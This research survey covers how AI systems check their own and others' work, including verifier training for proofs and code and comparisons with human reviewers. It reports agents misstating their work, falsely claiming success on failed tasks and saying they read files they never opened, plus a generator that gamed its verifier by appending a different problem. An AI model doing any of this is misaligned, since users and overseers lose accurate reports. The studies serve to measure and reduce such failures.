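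Models may judge physical tasks better because they can see more of the result. *CodeActionBench* (2026) had agents control robots by writing code and then report whether they had succeeded. OpenAI's Astra correctly reported success on 98.2% of its successful attempts and wrongly claimed it on 15.0% of its failures. Anthropic's Opus wrongly claimed success on 34.2% of its failures in one set-up and 26.8% in another. Astra also completed more of the tasks, so the model that did the work better also judged it better, but two models are weak evidence of a general trend. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models on similar tasks and found all of them overconfident. At first they expected near-complete success, then lowered their forecasts towards the real outcome as they worked. In Kaddour and colleagues' coding tasks, confidence usually fell during the work too, but by about as much for successes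 as for failures.

An agent can also claim to have done more than it did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review collections of files, such as the code for a payments service, and used the record of each agent's actions to see which files it had opened. A file counted as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. Even by this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of the 1,140 reviews. In 80.4% of those reviews, they either claimed to have read everything or did not mention the unread files. The table covers the Claude and GPT models, with 100 reviews for each model.

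| Model | Read every file | Misleading, among incomplete reviews | Misleading, among all reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 83% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 75% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 96% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 90% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 95% | 56% |

Smyth and colleagues found no sign in either model family that more capable models were more honest about incomplete reviews. Claude Fable 5 misled users less often overall than Sonnet 5, but much of the difference came from its finishing more reviews. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%. The researchers designed the tasks to make thorough review demanding, so these rates may not apply to everyday work.

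Despite these failures, the models may have been able to tell what they had left out, because they already had a record of which files they had opened. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look complete. If so, greater skill at the work would not fix the problem. OpenAI said it had reduced false claims in an earlier model, o3, by giving it impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

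AI agents may make fewer false claims when someone else can see the result. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations involving eight leading models. The agents claimed success to the customer in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks. The rate was only 3% for failed telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check whether the problem was fixed. Telecom tasks may differ in other ways too, and Advani says researchers would need more settings of this kind to establish that the customer's check caused the lower rate.

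## How models are trained to check, and what it has added

Getting better at a task does not reliably make a model better at checking it, so developers have begun to train checking directly. The simplest method rewards a model for correct verdicts, but a verifier can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 888 proofs written by other models, mostly for university-level problems. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but it rejected only 55.1% for reasons that matched those of expert mathematicians. The model that wrote a proof needs the reason as well as the verdict to revise it, so recent methods try to train verifiers to get both right.

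### A reward for matching expert scores

Shao and colleagues trained a verifier for mathematical proofs. An answer key is little help with proofs because faulty reasoning can produce the right number, and many problems don't ask for a number. The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems, had a DeepSeek model write proofs and revise them several times, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or missing details scored 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or gap scored 0.

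They then used reinforcement learning to train a model to describe the faults in a proof and score it. The reward was

reward = F × (1 − |s′ − s|),

where s is the expert's score, s′ is the verifier's, and F is 1 if the response has the required format and 0 if it doesn't. If the expert gave a proof 0, a verifier that also gives it 0 earns the full reward. One that gives it 0.5 earns half, and one that gives it 1 earns nothing.

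This reward ignores the description of the faults. A verifier that correctly gives a flawed proof 0 earns full marks even if it has invented the flaw, and a generator acting on its advice might rewrite a sound step and leave the real error alone. Shao and colleagues therefore had mathematicians score some of the verifier's analyses as well, according to whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. They trained a meta-verifier to predict these ratings and added its rating, M, to the verifier's reward:

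reward = F × (1 − |s′ − s|) × M.

The verifier now earns nothing for a correct score if M is 0. With meta-verification, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held back from training, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The improvement in the analyses is somewhat uncertain, because the ratings came from the same meta-verifier that had supplied the reward.

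Kong and colleagues also found a modest effect on verdicts. They trained Intern-S2-Preview, a 35-billion-parameter model, adding one component at a time, and tested each version on 94 proofs that were not in its training data.

| Verifier | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.6% | 23.9% |
| Rewarded for verdicts | 67.3% | 34.5% |
| Rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 72.1% | 33.9% |
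| With more expert-labelled proofs | 79.8% | 43.2% |
| With repaired proofs added | 77.0% | 18.6% |
| Accepting only if eight checks all accept | 85.0% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.5, without this training | 80.0% | 36.8% |

Rewarding reasons raised the catch rate by 4.8 points, or fewer than five proofs. Better-balanced training data made a much larger difference. Most of the expert-labelled proofs were flawed, so the model had learned to reject too readily. Kong and colleagues had models repair flawed proofs by following the experts' suggestions, then added to the training data about 1,200 repaired proofs that strong models had accepted. The false-alarm rate fell from 43.2% to 18.6%, while the catch rate fell by less than three points. The final verifier did better than GPT-5.5, although its training may have included other proofs of the same problems.

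### Rewarding the generator for honest self-assessment

Once Shao and colleagues had a verifier, they used its scores to train a proof generator. Because it tended to approve its own flawed proofs, they made it follow each proof with a self-assessment and rewarded both parts:

reward = F × [0.76 × P + 0.24 × (1 − |p′ − P|) × M].

P is the verifier's score for the proof, p′ is the generator's score for its own proof, and M is the meta-verification rating of the self-assessment. The table shows the reward when the format is correct and M is 1.

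| Verifier's score | Generator claims 1 | Generator claims 0.5 | Generator claims 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

When a proof fails, the generator receives a reward of 0.24 if it reports the failure and nothing if it reports success. A sound proof earns much more, so the generator gets the most reward by finding and fixing faults before it finishes.

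However, the formula does little to reward expressions of doubt. If a proof has a 60% chance of scoring 1 and a 40% chance of scoring 0, the self-assessment receives an average reward of 0.144 for claiming 1, 0.12 for claiming 0.5, and 0.096 for claiming 0, so the generator does best by claiming certain success. The formula also measures honesty by agreement with the verifier, so if the verifier misses a fault, the generator gets the full reward for missing it too.

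*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that the chipmaker Nvidia entered in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. The team trained one version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra with a similar reward for proofs but gave no weight to self-assessment. The full system used other copies of the model to check each proof. The official graders gave it 30 out of 42 points, one more than a gold medal required. Honest self-assessment may therefore matter less when a separate verifier checks the work.

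### How automatic labels replaced experts

As DeepSeek's generator improved, its errors became harder to find, and experts needed more time to label new proofs. Shao and colleagues first helped the experts by giving them several of the verifier's analyses with each proof, then realized they could automate the rest of the labeling.

In the automatic process, the verifier analyses each proof many times. When an analysis reports a fault, the model runs several meta-verifications, and the analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm the fault. If enough of the analyses that gave the proof its lowest score are valid, the proof receives that score as its label. If no analysis reports a confirmed fault, the proof receives a 1. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts.

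Repeating a check helps because a single check can easily miss a subtle fault. If each check has a 20% chance of finding the fault, 16 independent checks have a 97% chance of finding it at least once. A majority vote would almost always miss it, because at least nine of the 16 checks would have to find it. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* that majority voting barely improves a verifier, while rejecting a proof if any check reports a fault helps steadily. More checks also bring more false alarms, so the labelling process confirms each fault before counting it. Confirming a fault should be easier than finding it, as in Leike's argument about people confirming reported bugs.

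In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgements but give no figures. The process also cannot correct a fault that the verifier never detects. A proof with such a fault receives a score of 1, and the next verifier is trained on it as an example of sound work.

### What the contest results measure

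For the hardest contest problems, DeepSeek's system wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, or 4,096 checks before the first revision. It then chose the 64 best proofs, revised each one in response to eight different analyses, and repeated the process for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. The final generator wrote and checked all the proofs.

The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO, enough for a gold medal. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, it solved 11 of 12 problems completely and scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human entrant. Mathematicians graded these proofs for the team, outside the official competitions.

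DeepSeek's own verifier, rather than people, supplied the scores in a comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in an experiment on repeated revision. In the revision experiment, the generator's proofs scored higher when it had more chances to revise them, and the proofs it rated highest scored better than its average proof. But training had rewarded the generator for agreeing with that verifier, so these results are weaker evidence than the contest scores.

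Nobody can tell how many points verifier training added to the contest scores, because Shao and colleagues did not enter an otherwise identical system without it. Careful checking can help even without further training. When Huang, Tang and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro the 2025 IMO problems, it scored 13 out of 42 in a single attempt. Its score rose to 17 when it revised its work after repeated checks of each whole proof, and to 22 when it also checked progressively smaller parts. The researchers graded these proofs themselves.

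Moshkov and colleagues compared trained and untrained checkers more closely by having three versions of Nemotron verify 300 proofs. They treated the verdicts of a jury of three models from other companies as correct. One version of Nemotron had only general training, another had learned to write proofs through reinforcement learning, and the third had learned by imitating a stronger model's proofs, checks and meta-verifications. Each version judged every proof eight times.

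| Verifier and rule for acceptance | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| General version, all 8 accept | 68.4% | 22.8% |
| Trained to write proofs, all 8 accept | 87.6% | 64.2% |
| Trained on proofs and checks, all 8 accept | 95.5% | 69.1% |
| Both trained versions, all 16 accept | 98.9% | 81.3% |
| Both trained versions, at least 12 of 16 accept | 74.6% | 30.9% |

The two trained versions caught many more faults but also rejected most of the sound proofs. When the researchers required only 12 acceptances out of 16, they performed much like the general version. Training seems to have made them stricter but not clearly better at telling good proofs from bad. The comparison may be unfair to them, because the researchers deliberately included many difficult proofs to which the trained versions had given high scores.

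Strictness was still useful in the contest system. A false acceptance would end the search with a faulty proof, while a false alarm only delayed it, and the rejected proof could still be revised or used as a fallback. When a single version of the model did all the writing and checking, the one trained to write proofs scored 180 out of 210 points on 30 problems, and the general one scored 162. The difference reflects better writing as well as better checking.

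### Why refinement loops stall

Less selective verifiers are a problem in long verification-refinement loops because the loop stops the first time a solution passes, so each round gives a wrong solution another chance to be accepted. Suppose a wrong solution has a 20% chance of passing each check, and the revisions never fix it. The chance that it is accepted within ten rounds is 89%.

In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Chen Henry Wu and Aditi Raghunathan found a similar problem with Qwen3-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters. When the untrained model checked its own solutions, its scores rose from round to round while its accuracy hardly changed. This is called score inflation. A formula in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) helps to show what must be happening:

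pass rate = f + (1 − f − a) × q.

Here f is the share of faulty outputs that the verifier accepts, a is its false-alarm rate, and q is the share of outputs that are sound. If 20% of outputs are sound, f is 30% and a is 10%, then 42% of outputs pass. Suppose that after several revisions 66% pass, but still only 20% are sound and the false-alarm rate hasn't changed. The verifier must now be accepting 60% of faulty outputs, so the revisions have made faulty outputs more likely to pass. This can happen when the generator removes whatever the verifier flagged, such as a vague sentence, without repairing the underlying argument.

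Revisions can also damage good work. If every output goes through another revision, the share that is sound becomes

next q = q × (1 − d) + (1 − q) × r,

where r is the chance that a revision repairs a faulty output and d is the chance that it breaks a sound one. With r at 10% and d at 5%, a generator that is right half the time improves to 52.5%, but one that is right 80% of the time falls to 78%. Both would eventually settle at about 67%. A verifier that recognises sound work prevents some of this damage by ending the loop.

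Outside information can make such loops safer or more productive. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) found that gains in the coding loops it studied shrank quickly, but at most 2.9% of rounds lowered the quality of the work. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which three companies' models criticised their own work for ten rounds with nothing to check it against. The models changed less each round and mostly reworded their work. Adding a single outside check in the third round led the models to make substantial changes again.

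### Learning from a model that has seen the solution

Wu and Raghunathan's method trains a verifier to give better feedback without needing people to grade that feedback. A model that can't find an error in a solution can often find it when it also has a correct solution, because it can compare the two instead of solving the problem. The researchers use the model with the correct solution as the teacher and the same model without it as the student.

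The generator attempts a problem, and the student writes a verdict and feedback on the attempt. At each token, the training program compares the student's probabilities for the next token with those of the teacher, which has the reference solution in its instructions. It then moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. A separate reward gives the student 1 point if its verdict agrees with the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. Training minimises

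total loss = difference from the teacher + λ × verdict loss,

where λ controls how much the verdict counts. After training, the student checks new work without a reference solution.

The student learns from feedback it has written itself. When the researchers had it copy examples of the teacher's feedback instead, the loop did not improve. They suggest that a student trained on copied examples makes mistakes once its wording departs from the teacher's, because it has never practised continuing from that point.

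In one example, a sequence starts with the numbers from 1 to 2,020, and each later term is the average of the 2,020 terms before it. The task is to find the value the sequence approaches, rounded down. The generator answered 1,010, the average of the first 2,020 terms, rounded down, but the correct answer is 1,347. The untrained verifier accepted the solution, while the trained verifier rejected it and identified the mistaken assumption that the limit equals the average of the starting terms.

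The trained verifier's explanations are not always sound. In a problem about a slow watch, it correctly rejected a solution but criticised its figure of 140 hours for the elapsed time, then calculated the same figure itself. That feedback would give a generator little indication of what to fix.

### What self-trained verification added

The researchers tested the method on problems that Qwen3-8B had solved in fewer than 20% of attempts ("hard") or failed in all 32 attempts ("hardest"). The model then had up to 20 rounds of checking and revision. On the hardest mathematics problems, the trained verifier raised its final accuracy to 5.5%, about twice its accuracy with an untrained verifier. Qwen3-32B, a model four times larger, solved 2.7% in a single attempt. On the hard problems, Qwen3-8B with the trained verifier solved 27.4%, and Qwen3-32B without it solved 17.8%.

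The gains were larger on questions from chemistry, biology, physics and materials science:

| System | Hardest science problems | Hard science problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no checking | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained verifier | 2.1% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained verifier | 21.0% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, no checking | 8.9% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, no checking | 8.0% | 23.6% |

The comparison shows that a small model can outperform a much larger one if users spend more computing time on each problem and have a verifier that uses that time well. The untrained verifier used the same kind of loop and added almost nothing. The larger models had no chance to check and revise, so the comparison does not show that they would be worse if given the same opportunity.

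Part of the improvement came from better feedback. To separate its effect from that of better verdicts, Wu and Raghunathan supplied the correct verdict in every round and varied only the comments. On the hard mathematics problems, the untrained verifier's comments raised final accuracy by 5.2 points compared with saying only that the solution appeared wrong. The trained verifier's comments added another 3.2 points. The trained verifier was also better at choosing which solutions to accept. When both verifiers accepted the same share of solutions, three to five times as many of the trained verifier's choices were correct.

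On the hard mathematics problems, a trained verifier with 4 billion parameters worked nearly as well as the larger one. It brought the 8-billion-parameter generator to 26.4%, one point below the result with the larger verifier. A trained 1.7-billion-parameter verifier brought it to 21.7%, slightly above the 20.6% that the generator reached with its own untrained checks. Smaller verifiers make checking cheaper, which matters because a system may check each piece of work many times.

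### Training a generator inside the loop

Wu and Raghunathan then used the trained verifier to improve the generator, in what they call verifier-in-the-loop training. They kept the verifier fixed and started with a generator that had stopped improving under ordinary RLVR. The generator attempted a problem, received the verifier's feedback and revised its answer. They rewarded it only if the final answer matched the answer key.

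First attempts improved, even though the reward depended only on the final answer and the generator could have learned to rely on feedback instead. Without a verifier, its accuracy rose from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest mathematics problems and from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard ones. Continuing ordinary RLVR for the same number of extra steps brought no gain. With the trained verifier also available during the test, accuracy on the hardest problems reached 27.3%, compared with 16.1% for the generator trained only with RLVR.

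About four-fifths of the improvement in first attempts came from the chance to revise during training and did not require a trained verifier. When the generator practised with its own untrained feedback, its first-attempt accuracy across both groups of problems rose from 23.7% to 29.8%. With the trained verifier's feedback, it rose to 31.2%. The trained verifier made more difference after 20 rounds, when accuracy reached 43.3%, compared with 39.4% for the generator that had practised with its own feedback.

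### Why meta-verification helped in one study and not the other

Wu and Raghunathan also tried to reproduce DeepSeek's approach, in which a meta-verifier grades the verifier's feedback. They had no access to DeepSeek's meta-verifier, so they used GPT-5.2 instead, and the resulting verifier did little to improve the loop. This is compatible with Shao and colleagues' finding that meta-verification raised the rated quality of the analyses. Shao and colleagues did not test whether it helped a generator solve more problems, which is what Wu and Raghunathan measured.

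The meta-verifiers were also trained differently. DeepSeek's had learned from experts' ratings of real analyses, while GPT-5.2, which stood in for it, was a general-purpose model. The meta-verifier that Kong and colleagues used could see an expert's analysis of each proof, which makes criticism much easier to grade, and its ratings agreed with human ones 96.7% of the time. That may be why it improved the verifier's verdicts.

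The size of the model being trained may matter as well. Reinforcement learning teaches a model nothing when all its attempts score equally badly, and an 8-billion-parameter model may rarely write a good analysis of a subtle error. Self-trained verification avoids this problem by showing the model, token by token, what it would have written if it had known the solution. DeepSeek started with a much more capable model, which presumably wrote good analyses more often. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same model and problems, so these explanations remain untested.

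### What the training still requires

Both methods depend on work that people did beforehand. DeepSeek needed experts to score proofs and analyses before it could automate the labelling, and Kong and colleagues used about 2,000 expert annotations. Self-trained verification needs no expert to grade feedback, but it needs a reference solution for each training problem. Even the generator trained with its own feedback was rewarded for matching a known answer.

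Some researchers are trying to reduce this dependence. *ScalePRM* (2025) trained a verifier to grade each step of a solution, using labels from repeated automatic checks instead of known answers. A generator trained with that verifier did better on competition mathematics than one trained with the answer key. However, in some versions of the experiment, the generator learned to add a different problem to its answer, and the verifier graded that one instead. The generator earned perfect scores in training but got almost everything wrong in testing. The researchers could see this because their test problems had known answers, which suggests that developers will need some reliable labels for testing even if they can train without them.

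*On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) goes further, arguing that the extra information the teacher sees in the teacher-and-student method need not be verified as correct. The finding concerns models that learn to solve problems. It may not apply to verifiers, because their feedback is useful only if the teacher's extra information helps them identify real errors. The paper also cites several studies in which this kind of training made reasoning models worse at long chains of reasoning.

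### Verifiers for code, images and robots

For software, tests can take the place of an answer key. In *SWE-Critix*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to read the full record of a coding agent's work and decide whether the agent had solved the problem. GPT-5.5 first compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and explained what had made the difference. Their model learned to imitate about 10,000 of these explanations. It then judged roughly 109,000 further attempts, earning 1 point when its verdict agreed with the test results and losing 1 point when it didn't.

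The model's accuracy at judging attempts on new tasks rose from 57% before training to 66% after imitation and 78% after reinforcement learning. About 66% of the attempts had succeeded, so a verifier that accepted everything would have been as accurate as the model after imitation. But the model caught far more failures after imitation, 62% compared with 51 of 14,704 before training, though it also rejected 33% of the successful attempts. Reinforcement learning cut those wrongful rejections to 15% and raised the share of failures caught only slightly, to 64%.

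Filtering these attempts with the final verifier would raise the share of successes among those kept from 66% to 82%, but more than a third of the failures would still get through. The verifier did worse on the smallest of the three collections of tasks, where its accuracy was 62%, below the 68% it would have scored by accepting every attempt. All the attempts came from one model using one agent program. Hu and Chong have not yet tested the verifier on other agents' work or checked whether its explanations are correct.

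A critic can also help before the work is finished. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to interrupt a coding agent every five or ten steps and advise it on its general approach. The critics learned by imitating advice from Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers then trained the smaller critic further on Claude's choices of the best and worst of ten possible pieces of advice. The trained critics raised the share of tasks that six coding agents solved in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points.

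Untrained critics helped less, so the gains did not come just from interrupting the agents. After the imitation stage, another model judged only 29% of a sample of the critic's comments to be both correct and specific, compared with 67% of Claude's. One agent solved 8.8% of the tasks alone and 26.8% with Claude as its critic, but Claude's help raised the cost of each task from 5 cents to 28 cents. A small critic can pass on some of a stronger model's judgement more cheaply, but this experiment does not show that it could improve an agent as strong as its teacher or tell when a finished job was correct.

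*ExecuCritic* (2026) trains the critic and the generator together so that the critic doesn't fall behind as the generator improves, and uses the results of running the code to keep the critic's scores accurate. According to the paper, this also helps prevent reward hacking.

Verifiers for images can also earn rewards for their verdicts without really checking anything. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) addresses this by making the verifier draw a box around the part of the image that is wrong. A program can check this part of the explanation by comparing the box with the correct location, without a learned meta-verifier. The approach works for errors such as a missing cup or an object of the wrong colour, but not for a misleading argument in a report, which has no comparable location for a program to measure.

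Robots' tasks often lack both tests and simple labels, so *VeriFine* (2026), which trains models to reason about physical tasks, keeps a separate set of human-annotated examples. During training, the system compares the rewards the model gets from a learned judge with the model's performance on those examples. If the rewards keep rising but performance doesn't, the system selects informative failures for people to label, then retrains the judge on those labels.

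## How trained verifiers compare with human judges

Most studies of verifier training scored the verifiers against test results or experts' labels, without asking other people to judge the same work. They show that training can improve a verifier, but not that a trained verifier judges better than a human reviewer. Fewer studies compared verifiers with human reviewers directly, and nearly all of those comparisons favour one side in some way.

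### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison of trained verifiers and human judges needs a standard that comes from neither. One option is to plant flaws in the work, as in Leike's proposed trial. Another is to use work in which errors were found later. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) does this by testing verifiers on mathematics papers whose authors later corrected errors. This second approach covers only the errors that somebody eventually noticed.

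The faults should also resemble those reviewers meet in practice. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), AI reviewers accepted only about 1% of programs with planted bugs. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Shen, Zhang and Wang gave three Claude 5.5 models 55 faulty changes written by coding agents, all of which had passed a benchmark's tests. Every combination of model and effort setting accepted at least 45% of them. The two studies differ in other ways, and for 32 of the 55 changes the original request may not have required what the change got wrong. But *RTLReviewBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in code for computer hardware, where artificial faults understated how often AI reviewers miss real ones.

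A reviewer can find more faults without judging better overall. Suppose 10 of 100 changes are faulty. A person rejects six of the faulty changes and two sound ones, while an AI rejects nine faulty ones and 40 sound ones. The AI finds three more faults but raises 38 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if a missed fault does more harm than about 13 false alarms.

### How a verifier could surpass its labellers

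A model trained on human verdicts can become more accurate than those verdicts if the mistakes in them are random. Suppose five judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The chance that at least three of them are right is

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² ≈ 0.94,

so their majority verdict is right 94% of the time. Developers rarely collect five verdicts on every piece of work, but training on many pieces can have a similar effect. If labellers reject nine programs that can divide by zero and carelessly pass a tenth, a model that learns one rule for all ten will probably reject the tenth as well.

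Averaging does not remove mistakes that all the judges share. Suppose the five judges are still right 80% of the time overall, but one piece of work in ten has a fault none of them knows about. They are always wrong about those pieces and right about 89% of the others. Their majority verdict is now right only 89% of the time, and even a thousand such judges could not exceed 90%. A model trained on their verdicts would learn to approve work with that fault, much as the AI in Yudkowsky's example would learn to write reassuring essays.

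Developers can avoid this problem by using labels that do not depend on anyone spotting the fault. If they plant a bug themselves, they already know it is there. A program that crashes after a month also provides such a label, even if every reader missed the bug. A model can also outdo its labellers by checking the same work many times. DeepSeek's system, for example, checked the same proof 64 times.

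### CriticGPT against paid reviewers

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT, an early AI code reviewer from the GPT-4 family. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then rated AI-written criticisms of the altered code. Because they knew where the bugs were, they could easily tell which criticisms had found them. OpenAI then trained CriticGPT to write criticisms that would earn high ratings. Critics trained without the planted bugs did much worse.

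For comparison, contractors from the same pool also reviewed code. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took a median of about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT, which had no special training as a critic, both caught far more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. Raters preferred the models' criticisms to the human ones more than 80% of the time on this code, and 63% of the time on code with bugs that ChatGPT had made itself.

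Both sets of bugs were biased. Contractors had tried to plant bugs that an AI critic would sometimes miss, which made the test harder for AI, but CriticGPT had trained on similar bugs. People had already caught all the natural bugs, so that set left out bugs that people tend to miss. McAleese and colleagues thought the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, but also because they lacked specialised knowledge, such as how a particular software library works. The researchers had no doubt that some people could beat the models.

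CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. In another part of the study, contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. They wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and reported fewer invented problems than CriticGPT did. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, so they contributed mostly by removing false alarms.

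The researchers then tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person read its criticism and decided whether the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. They decided that it did in 24% of these cases. Second raters who had no criticism to read marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

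### Judging proofs

Models come closest to experts on the simple question of whether a proof is correct. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 judges assess more than 5,000 AI-written proofs. The judges had all competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. About a tenth of the proofs had two judges, who agreed 90.4% of the time. GPT-5 agreed with the human verdicts on 89.3% of a test set of 292 proofs, or 90.8% when the researchers took the majority verdict from five attempts.

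These figures measure agreement, which understates accuracy when the labels contain mistakes. If each judge is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, two judges agree with probability

(1 − e)² + e².

If errors are independent, agreement of 90.4% implies that each judge's error rate, e, is about 5%, so even a perfect verifier would match the human labels only 95% of the time. On the same assumption, GPT-5's majority verdict was right about 95% of the time, about as often as a single judge. The real error rates may be higher, because two judges can overlook the same subtle mistake and still agree. The judges also averaged around 400 proofs each in four weeks, and for most of that time they had an AI-written list of possible problems to help them. The study does not show how GPT-5 would compare with an expert who spent a day on each proof.

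Dekoninck and colleagues also trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the human verdicts. Training raised its agreement with those verdicts from 70.7% to 83.8%, and taking the majority verdict from five attempts raised it to 88.1%. The model did almost as well as its human labellers, but not better.

Human experts are still better than models at awarding partial credit. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, took correct solutions to six American olympiad problems and inserted errors meant to cost a given number of points out of seven. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would produce, and large differences count more than small ones. The experts scored 0.76 with each other. None of the 14 models reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and marking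 scheme, and the best scored 0.53 without them. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.63 when it argued for each possible grade before choosing one, compared with at most 0.50 using other methods.

Part of the difference may come from marking conventions. In *When LLMs Help – and Hurt – Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), graduate assistants agreed with undergraduate assistants on 87% of grades for the quality of students' solutions, but with an AI on only 67%. Disagreements between assistants often arose because one had missed an error. The AI often identified the mistakes correctly but took off more marks, or penalised students for skipping steps the course allowed them to skip.

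*Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) found that good AI graders matched human grades as closely as two experts matched each other, or slightly more closely. The comparison favours the AI because the researchers had first resolved the experts' disagreements, which probably removed some mistakes from the grades the AI was compared with.

Other studies report averages, which can hide poor judgement of individual proofs. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), an AI grader's average scores for 14 models correlated with experts' averages at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones, but the paper still recommends human checking of individual grades. In *QEDBench* (2026), experts passed 67.7% of AI solutions to university-level problems. The two AI judges closest to that rate passed 72.2% and 74.1%, but judges with similar pass rates can still disagree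 about which solutions are sound.

Official graders at the 2026 IMO, whose marking no AI had influenced, gave Nvidia's system 30 points. Moshkov and colleagues report that Nvidia's own verifiers put the total at about 32, as did a jury of three other companies' models that graded the proofs afterwards. All of the difference came from two problems on which the official graders gave one point each and the AI judges gave more.

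### Reviewing real code changes

CriticGPT was tested on short pieces of code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) instead tests AI agents on 1,000 bugs from pull requests in 98 open-source projects. Reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the change was merged and let the other half through, which were fixed later. The agents reviewed the original changes without being told there was a bug, and got credit if the bug was among their five most serious findings. The table shows the results for the best agent, which used Claude Opus 5.

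| Reviewer | Bugs the original reviewers caught | Bugs they let through | All bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviewers | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |
| Both together | 100% | 64.2% | 82.1% |

The reviewers scored 50% because of how the researchers chose the bugs, so the table does not show that the agent beats people by 22 points. If the researchers had drawn 80% of the bugs from those that reviewers caught, the reviewers would have scored 80% and the agent about 77%. The middle columns, which are more informative, show that the agent found nearly two-thirds of the bugs that reviewers had missed but failed to find a fifth of those they had caught.

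The agent reported about six problems per change, and Yang and colleagues checked only whether one of them was the known bug, so they did not count false alarms. Each review took the agent about ten minutes and cost $2.97, but nobody recorded how long the original reviewers had spent. People were better at catching code that would be hard to maintain, and agents were better at catching severe bugs and reliability problems. On 800 further tasks from one company's private code, the agents' performance fell by up to 25.5%. Finding many of those bugs required knowledge of the wider project, and the models could not have seen the private code in training, though they may have seen the public code.

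How often developers follow a reviewer's advice is a weaker measure, because they can ignore good advice or accept bad advice. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations and found that developers adopted 16.6% of AI agents' code suggestions, a significantly lower rate than for people's suggestions. The agents' suggestions they adopted tended to increase the code's length and complexity more than people's did.

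### Reviewing scientific papers

For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the papers' original reviewers and from three AI models. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered, and whether the reviewer had supported it with enough evidence. They also chose each paper's best and worst human reviewers.

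| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

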